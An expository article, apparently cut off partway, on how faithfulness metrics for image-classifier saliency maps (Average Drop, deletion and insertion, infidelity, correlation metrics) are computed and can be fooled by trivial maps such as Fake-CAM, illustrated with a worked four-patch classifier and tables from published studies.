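# Which explanation metric best shows whether a saliency map marks the pixels a classifier uses

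## Saliency maps and the problem of checking them

A saliency map scores each pixel of an image by its importance to an image classifier's output. It usually appears as a heatmap over a photograph or X-ray, with the important pixels in red. Engineers use saliency maps to find out whether a classifier relies on the object in the picture or on something that often appears with it, and medical researchers have proposed them as a safeguard for diagnostic software. Both uses depend on the map correctly showing which pixels the classifier uses. Researchers have devised automatic metrics to check this, but the metrics often disagree, so it matters which of them, if any, is reliable.

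### How saliency methods make a map

An image classifier takes in a picture's pixel values and returns a number between 0 and 1 for each class it knows. The numbers sum to 1, and each is the classifier's confidence in that class. A classifier for ImageNet, a collection of photographs used in much of this research, returns 1,000 numbers. It might return 0.93 for "goldfish", with the remaining 0.07 spread over the other classes. A saliency map concerns one of these numbers, usually the highest, and gives each pixel a score, so the map for a picture of 224 by 224 pixels holds 50,176 scores. The procedure that produces the scores is called a saliency method, and dozens exist.

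Gradient methods compute how much the classifier's confidence would change if each pixel changed slightly. They are fast, but a gradient describes only the effect of very small changes to the image, and it can be close to zero even where a pixel matters. Integrated Gradients, a well-known variant, therefore adds up gradients along a path from a blank reference image to the real one.

A convolutional network turns a picture into feature maps, small grids that each respond to some pattern. To make a class activation map (CAM), a method gives each feature map a weight for a given class, adds up the weighted grids, sets negative values to zero and enlarges the result to image size. The methods differ mainly in how they choose the weights. *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (Eshghi, Saadatfar and colleagues, 2026), a review of 57 papers on such methods, explains that Grad-CAM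 uses the average gradient of the class score with respect to each feature map, while Score-CAM masks the picture with each feature map in turn and uses the confidence that remains. The grid at the last layer often has only 7 by 7 cells (Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues, 2026, *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM*), so an enlarged CAM tends to look like a soft blob.

Perturbation methods need no access to the network's internals. They cover parts of the image, run the classifier again and give high scores to the parts that lower its confidence when covered. An early version slid a covering window across the image. RISE, a later method, applies many random masks to the image and averages the masks, weighting each one by the classifier's confidence on the masked image.

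Different saliency methods produce different maps for the same picture and classifier. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of the mathematics behind these methods, cites a comparison of six methods on four tasks. The median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 means the same ordering of features and 0 means no relation. Anyone who wants to use a map therefore needs a reason to choose one method over another.

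### Faithful maps and plausible maps

The obvious ground is whether the map looks sensible, and it is a bad one. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), a paper about language software whose distinction applies equally to images, separates plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the model's actual reasoning. (Some authors write "fidelity" for faithfulness.)

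Domeniconi and colleagues give a good example of how a faithful saliency map can differ from a plausible one. Suppose a hospital trains a classifier to tell whether an X-ray shows a tumour, and every training image with a tumour has a small cross at the bottom. The classifier will learn to detect the cross. A saliency map that marks the cross is then faithful, but a doctor will call it wrong because there is no tumour there. A map that marks a shadow in the lung would satisfy the doctor but misdescribe the classifier. It would also hide what the doctor most needs to know, which is that the classifier will fail on images from a hospital that prints no crosses. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* suggests that a plausible but unfaithful explanation like this may be the worst case.

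*AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2020) used explanation techniques to show that classifiers for COVID-19 in chest X-rays relied on confounding factors instead of disease. The same classifiers failed at new hospitals. A later paper on chest radiographs, *Image Embeddings Extracted from CNNs Outperform Other Transfer Learning Approaches*, lists the shortcuts as lateral markers, image annotations and borders. The implausible maps were the informative ones in this case, and the failures at new hospitals gave an independent reason to believe them.

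Usually we have no independent reason to trust a saliency map. *Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models for COVID-19 detection in chest x-rays* reports that gradient maps of correctly classified patients highlighted heart-monitor wiring, tubing and annotations, and says this was "possibly" reliance on a shortcut. That caution is justified. The classifier may have used the wiring, but gradient methods also tend to mark sharp edges whether or not the classifier uses them, and a wire is mostly edge. The map alone can't show which explanation is right. Saliency maps are sometimes wrong. *What Do You See?* (2020) shows an image that was misclassified because of a yellow square the experimenters had added, while the saliency map marked some hay.

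The same ambiguity affects studies that score maps by anatomy. *A Hybrid Approach for Brain-Tumor Detection and Classification from MRI Images* compares eleven saliency methods partly by how precisely they highlight the tumour, and warns that a method may appear to do well just by highlighting a very large area of the brain. Overlap with the tumour measures plausibility, so if the classifier used something outside the tumour, a faithful map would score poorly.

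Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, tested the safeguard idea on 303,768 decisions for each of two classifiers at the training hospital and two outside sites. They measured how strongly each map concentrated on the relevant region of the chest and whether that helped to detect errors. Adding this measure to an error detector that already used the classifier's confidence never raised the detector's area under the curve (a standard score for detectors, at most 1) by more than 0.011. For one of the classifiers, the relation between a well-placed map and a correct answer reversed from one hospital to another. These results are discouraging for the use of such maps to flag errors, but they do not show whether the maps were unfaithful, since a faithful map of a classifier that gets the right answer by using the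 wrong region would also have scored badly.

### Why the right answer is normally unknown

Every number inside a classifier is open to inspection, but people still have to guess which pixels it uses because there are so many numbers and they interact. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* (Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues, 2019) notes that networks learn non-linear combinations of features, which makes it hard to isolate any one feature's contribution. It also notes that a pixel means something only together with its neighbours, so a single dark pixel is not evidence of a tumour or of anything else.

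A person can't draw a ground-truth map, that is, a map of the pixels the classifier really uses, by hand either. An outline of the bird in a photograph may not match those pixels, because many bird species appear in ImageNet against characteristic backgrounds, as Domeniconi and colleagues observe, and the classifier may be using the branches. The right map depends on what the particular network learned, which nobody knows in advance. For this reason, *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) suggests that researchers should not claim faithfulness for explanations of deep networks until the question of ground truth has an answer, but few have followed this advice.

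Some theorists have tried to get around the difficulty by proposing axioms that any good saliency method should satisfy. These axioms rule out some bad methods, but not all. Tomsett and colleagues point out that a map with the same score on every pixel is useless, yet satisfies several of them. One therefore has to test a method on the actual classifier to find out whether it separates the pixels that matter from those that do not.

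### Metrics as proxies

Researchers test saliency maps by hiding pixels and measuring how the classifier's confidence changes. If a map is faithful, hiding the pixels it marks should change the confidence a lot, and hiding the others should change it little. Two families of metrics use this idea. Confidence-based metrics, such as Average Drop, mask the image once so that only the marked regions stay visible, then compare the confidence before and after. Curve-based metrics, such as deletion and insertion, remove or restore pixels step by step in the order the map gives and summarise the resulting confidence curve. Composite metrics combine several scores into one number.

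All of these are proxies for faithfulness, and their scores can misrepresent it. A map that marks every pixel leaves the masked image identical to the original, so the classifier's confidence does not drop and Average Drop gives the map a perfect score. A half-erased photograph may also be so unlike the training data that the response to it reveals little about how the classifier normally behaves. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) argues that faithfulness itself is an incompletely specified relation, and that each metric commits its user to one reading of what an explanation claims.

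The metrics need checking too. Tomsett and colleagues took their vocabulary from psychological testing, which has long had to judge tests of things that cannot be observed directly. A metric is valid if it measures what it is supposed to measure, and reliable if it gives consistent results. A valid metric has to be reliable, but a reliable metric may not be valid. For example, a metric that scored each map by how closely it traced the edges in the picture might rank saliency methods in the same order on image after image, but its scores would carry no information about the classifier, which it never runs. *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations* (2024) uses the same two concepts for the same practical reason: without ground-truth maps, one can test a metric's reliability but cannot directly test its validity.

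### What the choice of metric decides

The choice of metric matters because it determines which saliency method its inventors can call the best. In the review by Eshghi and colleagues, for example, the case for ScoreCAM++, a refinement of Score-CAM, rests on a sharply lower Average Drop and a gain in confidence. Domeniconi and colleagues propose RefineCAM, a way of sharpening CAMs, and ARCC, a composite metric, and then use ARCC to judge RefineCAM. On 1,000 ImageNet pictures, RefineCAM raised the ARCC score in 13 of 20 pairings of a CAM method with a classifier. They first tested ARCC separately, which is more than most inventors do, but a reader who doubts ARCC still has little reason to accept the ranking.

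How much hangs on the choice is plain from Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues (2026), in *Learn to Rank*. They present a saliency method named AHA, which they train directly on approximations of deletion and insertion, and compare it with eight others on the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet. The classifier is a vision transformer, a network that cuts the picture into square patches. These are some of their results for the class that the classifier predicted:

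| Saliency method | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) | Average Drop in % (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AHA, with three refinement steps | 0.1215 | 0.6485 | 12.47 |
| TIS | 0.1420 | 0.6381 | 11.25 |
| MDA | 0.1556 | 0.6112 | 48.67 |
| ViT-CX | 0.1750 | 0.5714 | 12.55 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.1857 | 0.5544 | 22.93 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.2858 | 0.4982 | 84.33 |

AHA scores best on deletion and insertion, and TIS, which removes sets of patches and records the effect, scores best on Average Drop, but the difference between them is small. The choice of metric matters more for MDA, which searches, image by image, for the ordering of patches that scores best on the evaluation metrics. MDA comfortably beats Integrated Gradients on both deletion and insertion, but its Average Drop score is more than twice as bad. Someone choosing between these two methods would reverse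 the decision if they changed the metric, even with the same classifier and images. The metrics all rank Grad-CAM last here, so they are not simply noise, but that is little help in picking a good method. Schinagl and colleagues themselves describe deletion and insertion as proxy measures with known shortcomings.

### Ways of testing a metric

The easiest way to test a metric is to see whether it gives a high score to a trivial map, made without regard to the classifier's reasoning. A high score shows that the metric is flawed, but a more sophisticated map may still fool a metric that passes this test. Experimenters can also check whether the metric ranks saliency methods in the same order from image to image, and whether two metrics that are supposed to measure faithfulness agree. They can also vary the settings, for instance by filling removed pixels with grey instead of black. If the ranking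 reverses, it depended partly on the fill colour.

None of this directly shows that a metric is valid. To show that, an experimenter has to build a classifier or a set of images for which the relevant pixels are known, or can reasonably be assumed, and compare the metric's scores with that answer. A weaker test is to degrade good maps deliberately and check that the metric gives them lower scores. But classifiers and images simple enough for the relevant pixels to be known may not behave like the ones people care about. Tomsett and colleagues encountered this problem early on, when they tried to generate ground-truth maps using rule-generated images like those in tests of human visual reasoning. They could get the maps only for very simple models, and set the results aside because they didn't indicate what happened with more complex ones.

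## How the metrics are computed, on a classifier with four patches

A classifier small enough to work out by hand can't show how a metric behaves on ImageNet, but it does show exactly what the metric rewards. Here is an invented one. Its pictures have four patches, a, b, c and d, each of which is either present (1) or removed (0), and it returns a confidence p in a single class:

p = 0.1 + 0.4a + 0.4b

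The classifier's confidence is 0.9 for the whole picture and 0.1 for an empty one, and patches c and d don't affect it. The ground-truth map therefore gives a and b the same high score and c and d zero. A good metric should rank this map above one that leaves out a or b, and above one that marks everything.

### Masking the picture once

Chattopadhyay, Sarkar and colleagues (2017) introduced Average Drop and Increase in Confidence in *Grad-CAM++*, a paper that also presents the refinement of Grad-CAM it is named after. They multiply the picture by the saliency map, pixel by pixel, so that a pixel with score 1 keeps its brightness and a pixel with score 0 turns black. They then run the classifier on the original and on the masked picture. If Y is the confidence in the class for the original and O is the confidence for the masked version, then over N pictures

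Average Drop (%) = 100 × (1/N) × Σ max(0, Y − O) / Y

A lower score is better. A fall in confidence from 0.8 to 0.4 counts as 50%. If confidence rises, the picture counts as zero, so a rise on one picture can't cancel a fall on another. *Revisiting the Evaluation of Class Activation Mapping for Explainability* (Poppi, 2021) gives the same formula for a single picture and uses it in a composite metric, ADCC.

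Increase in Confidence covers the pictures that Average Drop counts as zero. Masking can help a classifier if the background was distracting it, and this metric is the percentage of pictures on which that happens:

Increase in Confidence (%) = 100 × (number of pictures with O > Y) / N

A higher score is better. The size of the rise doesn't affect the score, so going from 0.80 to 0.81 counts as much as going from 0.2 to 0.9.

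The two metrics can disagree, as they did in the paper that introduced them. On ImageNet, Grad-CAM++ beat Grad-CAM on both, with an Average Drop of 36.84% against 46.56% and an Increase in Confidence of 17.05% against 13.42%. On PASCAL VOC 2007, another photograph collection, Grad-CAM++ again had the lower Average Drop (19.53% against 28.54%), but Grad-CAM had the better Increase in Confidence (21.43% against 18.96%). Chattopadhyay and colleagues still describe the VOC results as further support for their method.

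Zhang, Torres and colleagues (2023), in *Opti-CAM*, proposed a third metric, Average Gain, because a trivial map can do very well on the first two. DEEL's *Average Gain*, a page of software documentation, describes it as the relative increase in confidence when the map masks the input. The increase is relative to the room left above the original confidence:

Average Gain (%) = 100 × (1/N) × Σ max(0, O − Y) / (1 − Y)

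Higher is better. A rise from 0.8 to 0.9 counts as 50%, since the confidence could have risen by at most 0.2.

In the four-patch example, the ground-truth map leaves a and b visible, so the confidence stays at 0.9 and Average Drop is 0. A map that marks only a lowers the confidence to 0.5, a drop of 44%, and a map that marks only c and d lowers it to 0.1, a drop of 89%. The metric ranks these three maps correctly, but it also gives a perfect 0 to a map that marks all four patches. Average Drop penalizes a map for leaving out patches the classifier uses, but not for including patches it doesn't use.

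Every map scores zero on Increase in Confidence and Average Gain here, because no patch counts against the class and so no mask can raise the confidence above 0.9. Suppose instead that d lowers the confidence by 0.1 when it is present, so that the whole picture gets 0.8. A map that marks a and b raises this to 0.9, for an Average Gain of 50%, while the map that marks everything still scores zero. Average Gain can therefore separate a selective map from an indiscriminate one, but only on pictures where hiding some part raises the confidence.

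Zhang and colleagues also tested these metrics on ImageNet's hand-drawn object boxes, treating each box as a saliency map. Average Drop was 67.2% when they showed VGG-16, a convolutional network, only the contents of the box, and 44.0% when they hid the box and showed only the background. Taken at face value, this means that the background mattered more to the classifier than the object did. Zhang and colleagues point out that a network's decision depends on context as well as on the object, which must be part of the explanation. Another part may be that the boxes left less of the picture visible, or that an object in a black surround looks like nothing in the training data. Average Drop can't separate these causes because it measures only the loss of confidence.

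### Removing or restoring patches in order

Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) proposed deletion and insertion in *RISE* because they wanted a test that needed no human annotation. Deletion removes pixels in order of saliency, highest first, and plots the classifier's confidence in the class against the fraction of pixels removed. The score is the area under this curve. A good map should make confidence drop sharply early on, so lower is better. Insertion starts from an empty or blurred picture and restores pixels in the same order. Confidence should rise early, so higher is better.

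On the four-patch classifier, removing a, b, c and d in that order takes the confidence from 0.9 to 0.5, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1. The deletion score is the area under this curve, usually computed with the trapezoid rule, which averages each neighbouring pair (0.7, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1) and multiplies the sum of the averages by the step width of 0.25. This gives 0.30. Restoring the patches in the same order takes the confidence from 0.1 to 0.5, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.9, which gives an insertion score of 0.70. No other order gives a lower deletion score or a higher insertion score.

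A map that marks everything equally provides no order. If ties are broken at random, the confidence falls on average in a straight line from 0.9 to 0.1, and deletion and insertion both come out at 0.50. The curve-based metrics therefore detect a flaw in a map that got a perfect score on Average Drop. Random tie-breaking is essential because software that breaks ties by position in the picture might remove a first and b second, which would give the uniform map a deletion score of 0.30, the same as the ground-truth map.

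The idea of removing regions in order is older than *RISE*. Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, call it MoRF, for "most relevant first", and summarise it by the area over the perturbation curve, or AOPC. If f(0) is the classifier's score for the original picture and f(k) its score after k removals, then for L removals

AOPC = 1/(L + 1) × Σ [f(0) − f(k)], summed from k = 0 to L

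and averaged over all pictures. This is an area above the curve, so higher is better. The ground-truth map gets 0.56 on the four patches, while random orders average 0.40. If one removes the whole picture, AOPC and deletion always rank two maps of the same picture in the same way, provided that the steps and the fill are the same, because the curves start and end at the same points and both metrics depend only on the sum of the confidences in between.

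Samek and colleagues replaced squares of 9 by 9 pixels with random colours and stopped after 100 squares, which is 15.7% of the image. They repeated this ten times for each of 5,040 pictures per dataset and compared every saliency method with a random order. Stopping early means that the rest of the ranking doesn't affect the score, which makes sense if only the top of the ranking matters.

LeRF removes the least relevant pixels first, so a good map should keep the confidence high for as long as possible. *Evaluating Input Perturbation Methods for Interpreting CNNs and Saliency Map Comparison* (2021) uses MoRF together with LeRF and notes that one can convert the pair into deletion and insertion. With the four patches, removing d, c, b and a in turn produces the same pictures as restoring a, b, c and d, but in reverse order, so the area under the LeRF curve is again 0.70.

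This conversion requires the same fill for insertion and deletion, but Petsiuk and colleagues use different fills. They start insertion from a blurred picture, because the classifier may label an oval region on a plain canvas as a balloon. For deletion they use a constant colour, because a good classifier can often reconstruct a small blurred region from its surroundings. Later metrics such as ROAD and ROAR handle removed pixels differently.

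### When the patches depend on each other

In the additive classifier, the deletion and insertion scores add up to 1 for any patch order. The confidences for a set of patches and its complement sum to 1, and at each step the patches that deletion has left are the complement of those that insertion has added. Insertion therefore adds no information to deletion. But real networks combine features in non-linear ways, as Tomsett and colleagues stressed, and two small changes to the formula show how much that matters.

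Suppose either patch is enough, so p is 0.9 if a or b is present and 0.1 otherwise. A bird classifier might behave like this if it could recognise a species by its beak or by its tail. Or suppose the classifier needs both patches, so p is 0.9 only if both are present. In each case, we compare the order a, b, c, d with a, c, d, b, which wrongly puts b behind two patches that the classifier ignores.

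| Classifier | Order | Confidence during deletion | Deletion (lower is better) | Confidence during insertion | Insertion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | a, b, c, d | 0.9, 0.5, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.1, 0.5, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.70 |
| Additive | a, c, d, b | 0.9, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.1, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.9 | 0.50 |
| Either | a, b, c, d | 0.9, 0.9, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.40 | 0.1, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.80 |
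| Either | a, c, d, b | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 | 0.80 | 0.1, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.80 |
| Both | a, b, c, d | 0.9, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.1, 0.1, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.60 |
| Both | a, c, d, b | 0.9, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.9 | 0.20 |

On the "either" classifier, only deletion reveals the mistake. Inserting patch a alone raises the confidence to 0.9, so it makes no difference when b is added. During deletion, b keeps the confidence up until it is removed. On the "both" classifier, only insertion reveals the mistake. Removing a destroys the confidence at once, so deletion gives the same result for any order of the remaining patches. During insertion, the confidence doesn't rise until b is added.

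Average Drop behaves like insertion here. A map that marks only patch a has an Average Drop of 0 on the "either" classifier, even though it leaves out half of what that classifier can use, and 89% on the "both" classifier. Insertion and Average Drop test whether the marked patches are sufficient for the classifier's answer, while deletion tests whether the answer falls without them. The two kinds of test therefore miss different mistakes. Which mistakes matter depends on how the classifier combines its evidence, and the person using the saliency map usually doesn't know that. Petsiuk and colleagues sensibly report deletion and insertion side by side, since averaging them would lose some of the information they give separately.

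*Making Sense of Dependence* (2022), which presents a saliency method based on a statistical measure of dependence, argues for deletion over insertion. Deletion starts from the real picture, so its early steps test the classifier on images close to that picture, while insertion starts from an arbitrary blank image far from it. The argument is reasonable for the first few steps, but deletion ends at a blank image too, and its late steps count towards the area just like the early ones. The paper's own method does best on deletion, while RISE does best on insertion.

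*Making Sense of Dependence* explains this split by the shape of the maps. In a test with MobileNetV2, a small convolutional network, on 1,000 ImageNet images, sharper maps from its method did better on deletion and more spread-out ones did better on insertion. Zhang and colleagues, however, say that both metrics favour small, compact maps. The two claims may concern different saliency methods, so they need not conflict, but neither gives a general rule for correcting the scores.

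### Why only the order counts

Deletion and insertion use only the ranking from the map, so the map's shape can affect them only through that ranking. Gomez, Fréour and Mouchère (2022), in *Metrics for saliency map evaluation of deep learning explanation methods*, show this with a single Score-CAM map of a bird. They multiplied its scores by various constants and applied a softmax, which exaggerates differences but keeps the order. The resulting maps ranged from a broad glow to a small bright spot, but their deletion and insertion scores were identical.

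Two maps of the four patches can differ in their values and still get the same metric scores. The map (0.4, 0.4, 0, 0) gives each patch the correct score for the additive classifier. The map (1, 0.1, 0.05, 0) wrongly scores a ten times as high as b, and it scores b only twice as high as c, although c has no effect. Both maps give the order a, b, c, d, so both get 0.30 on deletion and 0.70 on insertion. Yet a person who looked at the second map would conclude that the classifier relies almost entirely on a.

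Gomez and colleagues propose two metrics that take the saliency scores into account, Deletion Correlation and Insertion Correlation. To compute Deletion Correlation, we remove patches in the map's order, as for deletion, and record how much the confidence falls at each step. The metric is the linear correlation between these falls and the saliency scores of the removed patches. Insertion Correlation does the same with the rises in confidence as patches return to a blurred picture. Both metrics run from −1 to 1, and higher is better. In the additive classifier, the falls are 0.4, 0.4, 0 and 0. The first map has a Deletion Correlation of 1 and the second has 0.64, so the metric detects the distortion.

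Deletion Correlation is meant to measure calibration, which means that a patch with twice the score should have twice the effect. Linear correlation is a looser standard, because adding a constant to every score leaves it unchanged. The map (0.9, 0.9, 0.5, 0.5) also has a Deletion Correlation of 1 in the additive classifier, although it gives the two useless patches more than half the score of the useful ones.

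Gomez and colleagues computed these metrics for several saliency methods on CUB-200-2011, a collection of bird photographs, with the convolutional network ResNet-50 as the classifier:

| Saliency method | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion Correlation (higher is better) | Insertion Correlation (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ablation-CAM | 0.0215 | 0.26 | 0.36 | −0.04 |
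| Grad-CAM | 0.0286 | 0.16 | 0.35 | −0.12 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.0161 | 0.21 | 0.35 | −0.07 |
| RISE | 0.0279 | 0.18 | 0.57 | −0.11 |
| Score-CAM | 0.0207 | 0.27 | 0.32 | −0.05 |

A different method wins on each of the four metrics. RISE is far ahead on Deletion Correlation but next to last on deletion, so its scores followed the regions' effects comparatively well, but it ranked the regions comparatively poorly.

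The values for Insertion Correlation are all slightly below zero. Gomez and colleagues take this to mean that the scores reflect the effect of each region no better than random numbers would, and they note that nobody had designed saliency methods with calibration in mind. But the classifier may be partly responsible. The "both" classifier's confidence rises in a single step, when the second of the two necessary patches appears. When confidence recovers in one jump like this, the sign of the correlation depends only on whether the patch restored at that step has a score above or below the map's average. A sensible map can therefore get a negative value just because the classifier's confidence doesn't rise until much of the evidence has been restored.

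The second part of their criticism of deletion and insertion, that half-masked pictures may be out-of-distribution inputs, also applies to their own two metrics. They projected the network's internal representations of 100 bird pictures onto a plane at successive stages of masking, along with those of 500 untouched pictures. By the time 40% of a picture was black, its representation lay well away from the untouched ones. Blurred pictures also moved away, though apparently less far. These results fit the criticism but are only suggestive, because projecting onto a plane distorts distances.

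### Comparing the scores with measured effects

Another group of metrics removes patches in combinations that do not depend on the map, instead of in order, and checks whether the map's scores match the effects. The simplest version removes one patch at a time and correlates the drop in confidence with the patch's score. A higher correlation is better. *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks* (2018) used this metric, often called faithfulness estimate, on both tabular data and images. In the additive classifier, removing each patch alone lowers confidence by 0.4, 0.4, 0 and 0, and the ground-truth map gets a correlation of 1.

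This metric can't score any saliency map for the "either" classifier, even the correct one. Removing only patch a leaves the confidence at 0.9 because patch b is still present, and vice versa. All four drops are zero, and a correlation with a list of identical numbers is undefined.

Removing several patches together avoids this. Bhatt, Weller and Moura (2020), in *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations*, define faithfulness correlation as follows. Fix a number of features, draw random subsets S of that size, replace the features in S with baseline values, and compute

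faithfulness correlation = corr( sum of the scores in S, f(original) − f(original with S replaced) )

over the subsets. Higher is better. With subsets of two patches, there are only six pairs to consider. On the "either" classifier, removing a and b together costs 0.8 and removing any other pair costs nothing. A map that marks a and b equally gets 0.77, and a map that marks only a gets 0.45. The metric now prefers the right map. It doesn't give it full marks, because adding up scores can't express the fact that two patches are substitutes for each other.

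A real image has too many possible subsets to test them all, so Bhatt and colleagues estimate the correlation from a random sample and warn that the estimate may be inaccurate. A map that marks everything equally gets no score, because the sums for all subsets of the same size are then equal. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* restates the metric with the condition that the correlation exists only if both quantities vary. Anyone averaging scores over many images has to decide how to handle the undefined cases, and leaving them out would favour a method that often produces flat maps.

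Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, replace the correlation with a squared error. Let I be a random change to the picture x, such as blacking out a square, and let Φ be the saliency map. Then

infidelity = average over I of ( I·Φ − [f(x) − f(x − I)] )²

The term I·Φ multiplies each pixel's change by its saliency score and adds up the results. This sum is the predicted fall in the classifier's output, and the term in brackets is the actual fall. A lower score is better, and zero means that the two match exactly for every change.

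Infidelity therefore depends on the scale of the scores, unlike the correlations. For the additive classifier, with one patch removed at a time, the map (0.4, 0.4, 0, 0) has an infidelity of 0. The map (1, 1, 0, 0) marks the same patches in the same proportions, but its infidelity is 0.18 because it predicts a fall of 1 where the real fall is 0.4. A uniform map that gives every patch 0.2 gets 0.04 and a blank map of zeros gets 0.08, so both score better than (1, 1, 0, 0) even though neither shows which patches the classifier uses. Many saliency methods rescale their maps to run from 0 to 1 for display, so comparing methods by infidelity can mislead unless the scale is settled first.

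The choice of I matters even more, because it largely determines which saliency method scores best. Yeh and colleagues prove that several well-known methods are each optimal for infidelity under some choice of change. If the changes are tiny and affect one pixel at a time, the best map is the gradient. If they remove one pixel at a time completely, the best map is in effect an occlusion map, made by covering each pixel in turn. With one distribution over random subsets, the best map gives the Shapley values from game theory, which credit each feature with its average contribution across all combinations of the others.

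By the theorem, the best map for the "either" classifier under this choice of I is blank, with an infidelity of 0, because removing one patch at a time never changes the confidence. For the "both" classifier, the best map under the same choice is (0.8, 0.8, 0, 0). This map predicts that removing a and b together lowers the confidence by 1.6, but the real fall is 0.8. Yeh and colleagues observe that small subsets test the importance of individual features and large ones test their combined importance. For images, they recommend removing whole squares, since the classifier loses very little information when scattered pixels are missing but their neighbours remain.

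### Settings that change the score

Two researchers can use the same metric and the same map and still get different numbers, because the formulas leave several decisions open.

One of these is the size of the steps. Samek and colleagues remove 0.157% of the picture at a time. Gomez and colleagues remove one cell of the map's original grid at a time, which is about 2% of the picture on a 7 by 7 grid. Large steps save computing time but can hide mistakes in the order of the patches. On the additive classifier, removing one patch at a time gives the orders a, c, b, d and c, a, b, d deletion scores of 0.40 and 0.50. Removing two at a time gives both orders a score of 0.50, because a and c disappear together.

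Stopping early can also hide mistakes. On the "either" classifier, AOPC after one removal is 0 for every map, because the classifier's output drops only after both a and b are removed. The same could happen on a larger scale if a classifier had many redundant cues in each image and the test removed only a small part of the image.

Confidence-based metrics do not specify how to turn the map into a mask. Chattopadhyay and colleagues use a soft mask for Average Drop, so a patch with a score of 0.5 keeps half its brightness. In a separate test of how well the maps locate objects, they use a threshold and set every score above it to 1. Suppose that a map gives a the score 1, b the score 0.5 and the rest zero, and that the additive formula also holds for half-bright patches. With a soft mask, the confidence is 0.7 and Average Drop is 22%. A threshold of 0.25 keeps b at full brightness, so the drop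 is 0. A threshold of 0.6, with everything below it blacked out, removes b, and the drop is 44%.

The result also depends on which of the classifier's outputs one measures. A network first computes an unbounded score for each class, called a logit, and then converts the logits into confidences between 0 and 1. Petsiuk and colleagues plot the confidence, while Zhang and colleagues' saliency method searches for the mask that maximises the logit. The two measures differ most when the confidence is close to 1, because a large change in the logit can then barely change the confidence.

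A two-class classifier might have a logit that starts at −2 and rises by 4 for each of the patches a and b. With neither patch, the logit is −2 and the confidence is 0.12. With one patch they are 2 and 0.88, and with both they are 6 and 0.998. This classifier is additive in its logits, but its confidences look much like those of the "either" classifier because the second patch hardly changes them. The areas under the insertion curves for the orders a, b, c, d and a, c, d, b differ by a quarter of the total range with logits, but by only about 7% of the range with confidences. Average Drop still works better with confidences, because it divides by the original output and a logit can be zero or negative.

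## Maps built to score well: Fake-CAM and direct optimisation

On the four-patch classifier, a map that marked every patch got a perfect Average Drop. Poppi showed that the same thing happens on real networks with Fake-CAM, a deliberately useless saliency method. Its map scores every pixel 1 except the top-left pixel, which gets 0. Multiplying a photograph by this map blackens one corner pixel, where the object is unlikely to be, and leaves the rest unchanged. The map is the same for every picture, class and network, so it carries no information about any classifier.

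Poppi ran Fake-CAM and several real CAM methods on all 50,000 validation images of ImageNet. These are some of the results (Average Increase is another name for Increase in Confidence):

| Saliency method | Average Drop in %, VGG-16 (lower is better) | Average Drop in %, ResNet-50 | Average Increase in %, VGG-16 (higher is better) | Average Increase in %, ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 66.42 | 32.99 | 5.92 | 24.27 |
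| Grad-CAM++ | 32.88 | 12.82 | 20.10 | 40.63 |
| Score-CAM | 26.13 | 8.61 | 24.75 | 46.00 |
| Fake-CAM | 0.15 | 0.38 | 45.51 | 47.54 |

Fake-CAM had by far the lowest Average Drop on all six networks tested. Poppi writes that it also had the best Average Increase on all six, but the paper's figures show this for only four. Score-CAM scored higher on ResNet-101 (47.93% against 43.98%) and ResNeXt-101 (47.70% against 42.43%).

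Fake-CAM's Average Increase of just under 50% is probably due to chance. Blackening a corner pixel slightly raises or lowers the confidence, and the metric counts every rise equally, however small. Real methods score lower because they hide enough of the picture to lower the confidence most of the time. Average Gain takes the size of the rise into account and should give Fake-CAM a score near zero.

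With a single mask, showing more of the picture nearly always helps. An extra pixel may restore evidence that the classifier uses, and it also makes the masked picture look more like the training photographs. It hurts only if it counts against the class. On ResNet-50, the average pixel score was 0.22 in Grad-CAM's maps and 0.44 in Grad-CAM++'s, so Grad-CAM++ left about twice as much of the picture visible. Some of the advantage that Chattopadhyay and colleagues reported for Grad-CAM++ on Average Drop may therefore come from bigger maps rather than better-placed ones. But size doesn't explain every difference, since on VGG-16 Score-CAM's maps showed less of the picture than Grad-CAM++'s and still caused a smaller drop in confidence.

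Deletion clearly separated Fake-CAM from the real methods. On a scale of 0 to 100, where lower is better, Fake-CAM scored between 31 and 49 on the six networks, and no real method scored above 21. Insertion, where higher is better, did so less dependably. On VGG-16, Fake-CAM scored 35.70, ahead of three of the five real methods, including Grad-CAM at 19.56. Nearly all of Fake-CAM's pixels tie, so the software's tie-breaking rule set their order, and those three methods therefore did worse than an arbitrary order.

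### ADCC, and a map that gets past it

Poppi's remedy is ADCC, a composite metric whose three parts each penalise a different fault. A different trivial map would get the best score on each part alone.

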